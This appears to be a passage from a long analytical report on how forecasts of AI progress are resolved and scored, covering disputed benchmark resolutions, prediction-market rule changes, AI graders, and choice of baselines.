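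Repeating the exercise is the only remedy that adds new information about the shared cause. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends testing forecasters over several separate periods, and the AI Futures Project and AI Digest ran their survey again for 2026. But this approach can take decades. The earlier estimate of almost 14 years to detect a shortfall from 80% to 70% coverage assumed ten independent intervals a year. If those ten carry only as much information as four independent ones, the estimate rises to 34 years.

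The years would also have to be comparable, but AI progress can speed up or slow down from one year to the next. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours for METR's time horizon largely extended the earlier trend, and a single new model soon made it look far too low. A forecaster who did well over several years of steady growth may have understood AI or may just have assumed that the trend would continue, and no one could tell which from the scores until the trend changed.

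## Deciding whether a prediction came true

A forecast can't be scored until someone decides what the outcome was. The coverage figures for the 2025 AI Digest survey are based on one fixed value for each of seven outcomes, although people could reasonably have argued for different values for most of them.

Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether and how a forecast came true. For a question about the best score on a benchmark by 31 December, the criteria have to specify which version of the benchmark counts, who runs the test, which tools a model may use, how many attempts it gets, and what the budget is. They also have to cover whether models not yet available to the public are eligible, which source to use for the result, and how to treat a score that a company achieves in December but publishes in January. The survey's organisers considered much of this and wrote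 long notes for every question, but there were still problems with their criteria.

### Benchmarks that changed during the year

OSWorld's maintainers update its tasks continuously. Greg Burnham, quoted by Epoch AI, warns that a July 2025 update changed most of the tasks, that the maintainers have since reworded 10% of the instructions, and that 10% of the tasks rely on live web data. Respondents therefore started from a score of 24.5% on one set of tasks, but the organisers graded their forecasts against a score on a largely different set.

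Epoch AI also corrected the final figure, from 66.3% to 72.6%. Since the median forecast was 60%, the correction doubled the error from 6.3 percentage points to 12.6. It also moved the best AI system's score from below the human result on the original tasks, 72.4%, to just above it. Epoch AI's appendix still discusses the 66.3% score, so its coverage figure for OSWorld may also be based on that score.

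The organisers foresaw this problem with Cybench and tied the question to the 40 tasks published in August 2024. But according to Planned Obsolescence, the score that settled the question covers only the 39 tasks that Anthropic reimplemented, of which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 (82%). Including the missing task would have made the score 80% or 82.5%, so leaving it out made little difference.

An error in the starting score probably mattered more. The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench result so far was 35%. Binksmith and colleagues later acknowledged that they hadn't known the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast was 62%, 27 points above the stated starting score. Adding the same 27 points to 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the respondents' biggest miss on a benchmark.

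For RE-Bench, the organisers asked respondents to forecast the best average score on the original seven tasks. The figure they accepted, 1.13, was Gemini 3 Pro's average on only five of those tasks. If the model had averaged less than 1.025 on the other two, its full score would have been below the median forecast of 1.1, and respondents would have been slightly too optimistic instead of slightly too pessimistic. The tasks' maximum scores also vary widely, from 1.25 to 2.53 according to Epoch AI, so the highest possible average over five tasks ranges from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are missing.

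Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten Gemini 3 Pro if anyone had run them on the benchmark. Forecasters tend to think about the best score models could achieve by the deadline, but graders can only use the best published score. The gap grows when tests are expensive or companies have reasons to withhold results.

### Attempts, testers and unreleased models

The same survey allowed 128 attempts on one benchmark and a single attempt on another. The starting RE-Bench score was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best result from 128 half-hour attempts at each task. This was acceptable because the run cost about $1,300, less than paying human experts for a comparable result. The rule was broad. In the prediction market *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7*, which copied the survey's question, any system counted if it had no "unfair advantages over human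 baseliners", and developers could use any tools and supporting software.

For SWE-bench Verified, the survey counted only a first attempt. The organisers rejected the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for o3 because it was the best of five attempts, and a working programmer can't check five solutions against hidden tests. The best score that counted at the end of December 2024 was 62%. Yet Epoch AI's table gives 71.7% as the starting score after the o3 announcement, and Epoch AI reports that some respondents argued from a starting point of 72%. Those respondents started about ten points too high, which may help to explain why the median forecast of 88% was too high.

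OpenAI supplied the FrontierMath score for the start of the year, and Epoch AI, whose results tend to be lower, supplied the one for the end. The year's gain was 16.7 points, but it would be 22 if the starting score were Epoch AI's own best result for o3. OpenAI had also commissioned the benchmark and held the problems and solutions for all but 50 questions.

OpenAI announced that score before the public could use o3. Binksmith and colleagues marked it "unconfirmed" because they could only guess whether the run had cost less than human experts would, but they still listed it as the best result. In the summer of 2025, Epoch AI added a fourth, harder tier of problems to FrontierMath. The organisers had written only "FrontierMath", and they used the original three tiers for their resolution. Including the new tier would have lowered the score.

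### Revenue and public opinion

The survey's outdated starting total for AI revenue combined figures from different months: $3.6 billion for OpenAI in August 2024, a projected $1 billion for Anthropic at the end of the year, and $100 million for xAI in November. A respondent who predicted the growth rate correctly but applied it to that total would have answered about $22 billion and looked far too pessimistic.

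xAI bought the social network X during the year, and X has plenty of revenue unrelated to AI. The organisers said they would estimate the part that came from AI, although the question was about "publicly reported" revenue. Respondents may also have disagreed about what they were forecasting. The organisers meant December's revenue multiplied by twelve. Epoch AI found that, of the 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to this annualised figure, two clearly referred to the whole year's revenue, and 22 could have meant either. Ajeya Cotra realised afterwards that she had misread the question as asking about the whole year's revenue, and her forecast was very close to that total.

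On public concern, the organisers asked what percentage of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem "by December 31st 2025", according to Gallup's monthly polls. They didn't say whether they would use a single month or an average. Epoch AI gives the outcome as around 0.625%, depending on the months averaged, while Planned Obsolescence gives the December figure as 1%. The median forecast of 2% was too high either way, but an 80% interval from 1% to 3% would contain only the second figure. The survey's coverage on this question therefore depends on a choice that respondents couldn't have known about.

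### When graders drop a question

Graders annul a question, dropping it from scoring, when they can no longer apply its criteria. Respondents to the 2025 survey gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from medium to high for persuasion, the risk that a model changes people's beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework, so the organisers annulled the question.

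A literal grader would have answered "no" rather than annul the question, because it asked whether OpenAI would report a high persuasion score by the end of the year, and OpenAI had not. The case for annulment is that respondents were trying to predict how persuasive the models would become, not how OpenAI would change its reporting.

The organisers also changed their minds about a second question. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues wrote that the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would resolve as ambiguous too, because the new framework tracked those risks differently. In the final results the question resolved "yes", and Epoch AI says GPT-5.2 seems to have met the original standard. The median forecast for that question was 30%. The table shows how the mean Brier score for the survey's median forecasts depends on these decisions.

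| Weapons question | Persuasion question | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Annulled | Annulled | 0.141 |
| Yes | Annulled (final decision) | 0.258 |
| Yes | No | 0.233 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.283 |

Always saying 50% scores 0.25. The forecasts are the same in every row, but they score well in the first, slightly better than that baseline in the third, and worse than it in the second and fourth. The last row is hard to defend because OpenAI never reported a high score for persuasion, but a reasonable grader could have chosen any of the first three.

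Annulment also removes questions selectively, because graders annul a question when something happens that its author didn't expect. Forecasters probably didn't expect it either, but anyone who had foreseen that OpenAI would rewrite its framework got no credit.

Annulment is fairly common even on well-run sites. Bosse and colleagues put the historical rate on Metaculus at about 8%. They estimated a rate of about 4% for their own machine-written questions, after an expert forecaster checked 100 by hand, spending an average of 13 minutes on each, and found three that needed annulment. A US government shutdown had stopped the source for one question from collecting figures, and the sources that the criteria allowed for the other two didn't publish the figures needed.

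### Cotra's ten tasks

Benchmark questions at least end in a number. In January 2026 Cotra also made predictions about ten practical tasks, two in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do the easier task in each pair by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for the harder one. Planned Obsolescence (2026) published her check of all ten as of 13 August. (The year still had months to run, so "not done" in the table isn't final.)

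| Task | Chance given | Status in August |
|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
| Match a top player at the card game Slay the Spire 2 | 20% | Not done |
| Organise a child's birthday party | 80% | Unclear |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Clearly not done |
| Make a coherent four-minute video | 80% | Close |
| Make a film that could pass for a festival entry | 20% | Not done |
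| Make a visual novel as good as the worst that sell | 80% | Probably done |
| Make a long text game as good as a named classic | 20% | Clearly not done |
| Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done |
| Write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue | 20% | "Beaten in spirit" |

The Olympiad prediction was the easiest to grade. It concerned a fixed exam with official marking, and several AI systems got full marks in July. People can disagree about which problem was the hardest, but that doesn't affect whether the prediction came true, because those systems solved every problem.

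Cotra's Pokémon prediction was less precise, because it didn't specify whether the comparison with a ten-year-old was about hours played or something else. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one of the games in May after playing for months, and Claude Fable finished another in June in about 50 hours. Cotra now thinks the fairest measure is how much computation the child's brain and the model each use, and Fable did much better than a child on that measure. She thought the two were not far apart on hours played, so the choice of measure made little difference for Fable's run, though it would have mattered a great deal for the run that took months.

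The prediction about a research paper was the hardest to judge. By August, AI agents had solved more than a dozen open mathematical questions, with proofs or counterexamples verified by formal proof checkers. Cotra announced on X that her prediction had been proved wrong. Several people replied that AI agents still couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper on their own. Her January wording, "write a paper", supports the critics, but she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. She therefore called the prediction ambiguous and "beaten in spirit".

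This judgement changes Cotra's average Brier score over ten predictions by 0.06, because a forecast of 20% scores 0.64 if the event happened and 0.04 if it didn't. For comparison, a calibrated forecaster with these probabilities expects an average of 0.16. Cotra's reading is easier to trust because it counts against her. But only the forecaster knows the spirit of a prediction, and another forecaster could appeal to it to excuse a miss.

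The wording of a prediction can also change between the forecast and the grading. In January the Slay the Spire task was to win about as often as a top player. The August version refers to a top player "who's been playing for 50 hours", which is presumably an easier standard. The change might affect the grading at the end of the year. It made no difference in August because, even with software built specially for the game, AI agents had won only 6 of 10 runs at the basic difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one.

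### Unclear wording and missing evidence

Cotra described the birthday party quite precisely, specifying about 20 guests, invitations and replies, food, a cake and decorations, all within a budget and any dietary restrictions. She called the prediction unclear because she knew of no documented case in which an AI agent had done the whole job. She thought agents might be able to do it, but only with more preparation and expense than anyone would want to put into a child's party.

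She had no record of an AI-planned wedding either, but in that case she was confident there hadn't been one. Companies have an obvious incentive to automate wedding planning, and she expected she would have heard about the first success. A lack of reports is strong evidence that something hasn't happened when people have good reason to try it and to publicise it, and weak evidence otherwise.

The visual novel prediction has both problems. "Decent" is vague, and so is a comparison with the "trashiest" games on sale. There is also no record of the specified test, in which a model makes the whole game from a one-paragraph prompt. Some games on the online shop Steam are advertised as made almost entirely by AI, but Cotra suspects that most of them involved more human work than that.

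Better wording can fix the first problem, as long as the forecaster writes it before the outcome is known. Fixing the second requires someone to attempt the task. Cotra planned for this in January by allowing the AI a budget of about what a person would charge for the same work. Where a direct test was impractical, she would rely on the judgment of friends who understand current AI well. That gives her an answer, but one based on what a small group believes AI can do.

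A more precise definition doesn't necessarily make a prediction easier to check. Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated, which she defined numerically: if the leading company fired all its technical staff, its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. No company is likely to run that experiment. By August she preferred a milestone that is easier to understand but just as impossible to observe: the point at which the leading company would be better off losing all its human technical staff than its AI agents.

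### AI models as graders

Cotra delegated much of the checking to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. They agreed about the computer games to be designed from a prompt but not about the birthday party. Fable judged that the party had probably happened without anyone documenting it, Sol judged that it probably hadn't happened, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's view. Fable also judged at first that AI had already made the four-minute video, but when Cotra asked the models for the best specific examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. Asking any AI grader for examples is a sensible check because a person can then look at them.

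Bosse and colleagues measured the reliability of such graders on a larger scale. They had AI agents resolve all 1,499 of their questions. In a sample of 100, the expert found two wrong answers and two questions that the agents should have annulled. The agents annulled only five questions in total, but the expert's results imply that they should have annulled almost 60. The agents running on Gemini 3 Pro would have annulled none, because they tended to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source.

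Grading errors of even a few per cent distort the record of very confident forecasts. If graders marked 2% of outcomes the wrong way round, events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 99% would appear to happen only about 97% of the time, so the apparent failure rate would be about 3% instead of 1%.

Agreement between AI graders is also weaker evidence than it seems, because similar graders can make the same mistakes. Two copies of the Gemini agent with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with a third copy, which had different instructions, on about 100. Fable and Sol come from different companies, which reduces this risk, but they search much the same web.

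### Sources, judges and panels

Naming a single data source leaves the least room for argument. Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Mythos* lists the rules of a market about how a new Anthropic model would first appear on a public coding leaderboard. The rules specify which page to check and when, at noon Eastern time on the day after the model appears. If the page is down, the first later reading counts, and if it stays down for a week, the market resolves "no". Traders could hardly dispute the result, but it would interest few people outside the market.

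How a question resolves can depend on one person's word. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* includes a question from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament on whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

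A named judge can weigh evidence that no leaderboard captures, and the question will almost certainly get an answer. But the forecast then combines a prediction about AI with a prediction about the judge. Someone who thinks there is a 12% chance that such a system will exist by 2030, and a 75% chance that Bostrom would say so if it did, should answer 9%. Another forecaster could give the same answer with quite different views about AI. Judges can also change their standards or decline to comment.

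Having a panel decide whether a prediction came true reduces the dependence on any one person. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel for the chance that more than half of the panel's members will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of such agreement at 80%.

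Nobody could test a system in every occupation, so the vote provides a practical way to decide whether it meets the definition. But members may not have the same definition in mind. A footnote in the institute's announcement describes the milestone as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile. A member who remembers the footnote might vote "no" on a system that meets the main definition. The panel will also have to keep operating, with a comparable membership, for as long as the question stays open.

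Forecasters often judge their own questions, as Cotra did. Eli Lifland made the resolution decisions for the 2025 survey and chose the scoring method, so he committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard, according to the AI Futures Project. This was a sensible precaution for a survey with so many borderline decisions because it removed the temptation to favor his own forecasts for a public win, but a judge who had made no forecasts would be better.

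### How markets settle disputes

Betting markets need stricter procedures because people lose money when a resolution goes against them. On Polymarket, someone proposes an answer and others can challenge it. After two challenges in one market, the decision passed to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, whose votes are weighted by how many tokens they own (The Defiant, 2026). Critics say large holders can exploit ambiguous rules. Disputed Polymarket events had a trading volume of about $972 million, according to Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), who examine whether language models could make these decisions as well as the token holders.

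One dispute over an AI market concerned Anthropic's Claude Mythos. After a leak in March 2026 revealed the model's existence, Polymarket let people bet on when Anthropic would release it to the public. Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Mythos released by…?* (2026) preserves the original rules, under which a model counted only if it was called "Claude Mythos" or if Anthropic or a consensus of credible reports confirmed that it was the leaked model.

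On 9 June Anthropic released Fable, a model from the Mythos family under another name. Polymarket then added a sentence to the rules saying that any model Anthropic officially described as "Mythos-class" or similar would count. Fanpage.it's *Polymarket ha fatto arrabbiare chi ha scommesso sull’arrivo di Claude Mythos*, an Italian news report, says that people who had bet on other dates were angry and argued that Fable was much more limited than the leaked model. Total bets had reached nearly $3 million. Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 9, 2026?* (2026) records that the market for 9 June resolved "yes". Four days later, Orrery's automated rating of the market's resolution risk was still "low".

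The new sentence seems to broaden the old one rather than explain it, since a model can belong to the same class as the leaked model without being that model. A trader who expected in May that Anthropic would hold back the leaked model and release a weaker related model would have had good reason to think "yes" unlikely under the original rules. That trader would have lost the bet despite being broadly right about what Anthropic did. Using the May prices to judge whether the market was calibrated therefore means comparing forecasts of one event with the outcome of another.

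Mint's *How a student's surefire bet on Polymarket went to zero* describes a dispute over dates that could easily arise with AI forecasts. People had bet on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold some in the last week of May but disclosed the sale on 1 June. Polymarket announced that the news had to be public by the deadline, so 1,838 accounts lost the $3.8 million they had bet on a sale. Experienced traders defended the decision because Polymarket had applied the same rule before and a market that accepts late information might never close. A benchmark question would raise the same problem if a laboratory tested a model in December and published the score in January.

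Platforms call such announcements clarifications, and they can move prices even when there is no new event. On Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, traders had bet on who would officially lead Venezuela on 1 June 2026. In April, Kalshi clarified that the jailed Nicolás Maduro would still count as leader under its rules. The price of his contracts rose sharply, and the price of the interim president's fell sharply. Some traders had spotted the ambiguity weeks earlier and tried to profit from it, so the price had partly reflected forecasts of how Kalshi would interpret its own rules.

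### Precise questions and important ones

Questions that are easier to settle are usually worse measures of what people want to know. Epoch AI makes this point about RE-Bench, which is meant to track the automation of AI research. Its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real research with millions of lines of code, so even a very high score wouldn't show that AI can do a researcher's job. Cotra has a similar complaint about the Gallup poll. She would prefer to forecast how highly people rank AI among political issues, but she knows of no regular survey that measures this.

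Precise criteria can also introduce a bias. Cotra chose her milestone tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and she points out that this makes them disproportionately easy for AI systems. If a task has a clear definition of success, developers can train models on it, and a model can often check its own work. Progress has been much slower in organising a wedding, which involves vague wishes and unreliable suppliers, than in mathematics. A forecaster judged only on precise questions may look too cautious about AI, even if their expectations for messier work were about right. Cotra therefore hesitated to raise her probabilities for the most extreme outcomes just because the milestones were arriving early.

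Surveys can ask both kinds of question and report the results separately. For the broad questions, organisers can name the judge in advance, and a fallback in case the judge or source is no longer available. Forecasters could also give one probability that AI will be able to do a task and another that someone will have demonstrated it by the deadline. For the birthday party, these might be 80% and 40%. Graders could score the second probability without guessing whether AI could do something nobody has tried.

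## How the choice of questions and baselines changes the verdict

A forecaster's score depends on which questions the organisers chose, even when nobody disputes the answers. Nearly everyone gets a better Brier score on questions about far-fetched events than on questions that could go either way. Question writers often prefer uncertain and newsworthy events because people want to read about them, which makes forecasters look worse.

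In March 2023 an outside analysis that used only some of Metaculus's AI questions found a Brier score of 0.237, barely better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Metaculus replied with *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, which covered all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI and found a score of 0.207. Picking probabilities at random would score about 0.33. Whether 0.207 is good depends on how predictable the events were, since even a forecaster who knew an event's true probability would expect to score 0.21 or worse if that probability was between 30% and 70%. Metaculus concluded that it had too little data to say whether the forecasts were well calibrated.

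The type of question can also change who seems to be ahead. On ForecastBench, AI systems matched superforecasters in May 2026 on questions generated from datasets, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, but took longer to do so on questions from prediction markets, which more often require judgement about one-off events. The benchmark gives the two types equal weight, but Dominus notes that the superforecasters' results cover 57 resolved market questions and 521 dataset questions, so each market question counts about nine times as much. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) also reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions ("If this happens, how likely is that?") than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

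### A forecaster who is both too cautious and too bold

Suppose Carol answers questions about whether an AI model will reach a certain benchmark score by December and questions about whether a certain share of companies will be using AI by then. She gives every event a 60% chance. In the long run, 80% of the benchmark events happen and 40% of the adoption events do. The table shows her expected results on sets of 20 questions.

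| Benchmark questions | Adoption questions | Events Carol expects | Events that happen | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 12 | 16 | Much too cautious |
| 15 | 5 | 12 | 14 | Too cautious |
| 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 | Calibrated |
| 5 | 15 | 12 | 10 | Too bold |
| 0 | 20 | 12 | 8 | Much too bold |

Carol's beliefs are the same in every row. She looks best in the middle row, but only because two large errors cancel. A company that relied on her adoption forecasts would still buy too much software.

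Some people think AI forecasters make errors like Carol's. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. Epoch AI thinks the AI Digest survey largely supports this, although revenue grew faster than either camp expected. The survey's questions were skewed towards the worldview behind *AI 2027*, in which automated AI research leads to rapid progress and severe risks, so about half concerned benchmarks related to AI research. Labour economists would probably have asked more about wages and adoption, and the same respondents might have scored quite differently on those questions.

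### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 people in 2022, is the largest published test of superforecasters and subject experts on the same AI questions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much over four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

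By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Participants made these forecasts in 2022, most of them before ChatGPT existed. The events were up to three years away, so the results are weaker evidence about one-year forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute published the probabilities that each group gave to what happened on four AI benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions up to postgraduate level), QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems achieved a gold-medal performance in July 2025.

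| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did poorly and the superforecasters did much worse, but across all resolved questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the tournament's most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

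These results are compatible because four questions are only about a tenth of 38. If we treat the four outcomes as yes-or-no events, the superforecasters' average Brier score on them is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. To make up for that, the superforecasters would need an advantage of only about 0.03 per question on the other 34. (The institute used a different scoring method, so this is just an illustration.)

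The superforecasters did have an advantage on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50, compared with $3.50 for the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate. If the organisers had asked more questions about AI and fewer about energy, the experts might well have won.

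The institute also compared participants with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change also avoids large overestimates, such as expecting a new industry to grow thirtyfold. But the comparison combines all 38 questions, and the no-change rule must have done very badly on the benchmarks, where scores rose by more than people expected.

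Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's forecast. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the "no change" baseline, but none that they beat the trend. The claim that forecasters can't beat a simple rule is therefore true of individuals but doubtful for the group.

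### The Metaculus AI Progress tournament

In an older tournament, forecasts erred in opposite directions even within AI. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, commissioned the tournament from Metaculus in 2019. It offered prize money, and its questions had horizons from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously by June 2023.

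For each question, Prieto took the site's combined forecast at the time the question closed and found the percentile at which the true value fell. Prieto reversed the scale for questions where a low number meant fast progress, so a high percentile always meant that forecasters had expected too little progress. Over all the questions, the percentiles were spread evenly enough to be consistent with no bias, but the results for the four categories looked different.

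| Category | Example | Forecasters' error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on an image-recognition test | Expected too little |
| Computing power | Performance of the best graphics chips per dollar | Expected too much |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a subfield | Expected too much |
| Economic indicators | Stock-market value of technology companies | Expected slightly too much, but not significantly |

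As with Carol, errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the total. Some of the underestimates were also small in practical terms. On one image-recognition benchmark, Metaculus forecasters expected a score of 57.4 and the result was 58.7, but their forecast range was so narrow that the result was at its 97th percentile.

Prieto warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the analysis, and doubted that some of the measures had much to do with AI progress. Some questions concerned the world's top 500 supercomputers, which are used mostly for scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. In the discussion under *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto added that the worst misses on computing power came from a temporary jump in chip prices, probably caused by the pandemic and cryptocurrency mining. The evidence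 that forecasters expected too much is therefore weaker than the evidence that they underestimated progress on benchmarks. Prieto was about 80% confident that they had underestimated benchmark progress, but expected them to have learned from it.

The ranges given in the tournament were also too narrow. When forecasters expected too much, the outcome fell below their 10th percentile more often than it fell between their 10th percentile and their median. For a calibrated forecaster, an outcome between those two points is four times as likely as one below the 10th percentile. Correcting the average error would not have made the ranges wide enough.

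### Skill against a baseline

Graders can allow for the difficulty of a set of questions by comparing each forecaster with a baseline forecast, a simple rule applied to the same questions. For scores on which lower is better, the usual measure is

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score).

Skill is 100% for a perfect forecast, zero for one that matches the baseline, and negative for one that does worse. Metaculus's score of 0.207 on AI questions gives it a skill of 17% against a baseline of always forecasting 50%. If 30% of the events asked about had happened, always forecasting 30% would have scored 0.21, and Metaculus's skill against that baseline would have been about 1%.

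ForecastBench results show how much the choice of baseline matters. In August 2026, the superforecasters' adjusted Brier score on market questions was about 0.060. Dominus calculates that copying the market price would have scored about 0.077. The superforecasters' skill was therefore 76% measured against always forecasting 50%, but only 22% measured against copying the market. The smaller figure is still impressive, since a market price already reflects many people's knowledge.

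If events are partly random, no forecaster can reach a skill of 100%. Nobody knows where the limit is, so a skill of 22% could be most of what anyone can achieve or only a small part. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) asks whether top human forecasters are already close to the limit, in which case AI systems will level off near them, or whether much better forecasts are possible.

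Simple baselines are often hard to beat outside AI too. In Philip Tetlock's study of expert political judgement, experts struggled to beat base rates when forecasting changes of leader, policy and economic indicators. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) argues that reviewers exaggerated how badly those experts did. Tetlock did not find that the experts were no better than chance.

In Prieto's analysis, about 70% of the tournament's forecasts beat a uniform distribution, which spreads probability evenly over the allowed range. That share is easy to misread as mediocre, because even a perfect forecaster can fail to beat this baseline on many questions. A Metaculus employee commenting on *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* pointed out that someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice beats a uniform distribution only two times in three, because the dice land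 on an unlikely total the rest of the time. The average score is therefore a better guide than the share of questions on which a forecaster beats the baseline.

### Baselines for steep trends

"No change" and "the trend continues" are nearly the same forecast for a quantity that hardly moves. But scores on AI benchmarks can rise from almost zero to almost 100% in two years, so graders have to decide what continuing the trend means. A straight line adds the same number of points each year, while an exponential multiplies the score by the same factor. Neither can continue for long, because scores can't exceed 100%. Graders can also treat the score as a probability and fit a straight line to its log odds. The resulting curve rises slowly at first, steeply in the middle and slowly again near the top.

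These rules can give very different results on FrontierMath. The best score rose to 40.7% during 2025, from 24% if one counts OpenAI's announcement about o3 and from 2% otherwise. The table projects both versions of that year's progress to the end of 2026.

| Rule | Forecast if 2025 began at 2% | Forecast if 2025 began at 24% |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 41% | 41% |
| Straight line | 79% | 57% |
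| Exponential | Over 800% | 69% |
| Straight line in log odds | 96% | 60% |

Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. Ajeya Cotra's forecast for the end of the year, perhaps 80%, was much better than any rule in the right-hand column, but no better than the straight line in the left-hand column and much worse than the line in log odds there. The same forecast can therefore look insightful or unnecessary depending on how a grader treats one announcement and which scale the grader chooses.

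This doesn't make log odds the right scale for every benchmark. The 96% came from only two data points, and anyone choosing a rule after seeing the result can find one that fits. But raw scores tend to mislead people when a benchmark is new. Todd admits overlooking that, if progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as from 10% to 20%.

The verdict also depends on the period used to fit the baseline. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was reasonable given the uncertainty, but they turned out too low. They would have looked high compared with a baseline fitted to the years before 2024 and low compared with one fitted to the most recent year.

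Participants in the 2022 tournament were sceptical of a steep trend in AI spending, even when they could have consulted an estimate of it. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts of spending growth with Epoch AI's estimates of 34% to 91% a year. The superforecasters predicted 6% to 11% a year and the experts about 6% to 20%. Over three years, spending would grow to between 2.4 and 7 times its starting level at Epoch AI's rates, and to no more than 1.4 times at the superforecasters' rates.

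Extending a trend also worked well for predicting progress in AI forecasting. In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues drew a straight line through past results on ForecastBench and found that AI systems might match superforecasters in about a year. The LEAP panel gave later dates for AI systems to surpass superforecasters. Its medians from February 2026, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. This time the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did. By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute judged that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. Surpassing is a higher standard than matching, but the straight line still looks better than any of the three medians.

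### Are forecasters systematically too slow about AI?

The case that forecasters underestimate AI progress rests on misses by several groups over several years. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores through the platform Hypermind. Forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on MATH by mid-2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. Participants in the 2022 tournament then underestimated all four AI benchmarks, and Metaculus underestimated benchmarks as a category. Respondents to the AI Digest survey were unusually optimistic about AI, yet revenue in 2025 was nearly twice their median forecast. Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts up to October 2026 and concludes that almost everyone expected slower progress than occurred.

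These misses are not all independent, because MATH and MMLU appear in more than one of the exercises. One model, Minerva, raised the best MATH score from 7% to 50% in July 2022, while the tournament was under way. *AI Forecasting* (Steinhardt, 2023) notes that the superforecasters' first-round 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, apparently because they had overlooked Minerva. They later raised their forecasts.

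The opposing view is that the pattern depends on who answered and what they had to predict. Steinhardt compared several groups' forecasts for the same two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, in June 2023. Steinhardt's own forecast was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU, and Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was far outside the range they expected.

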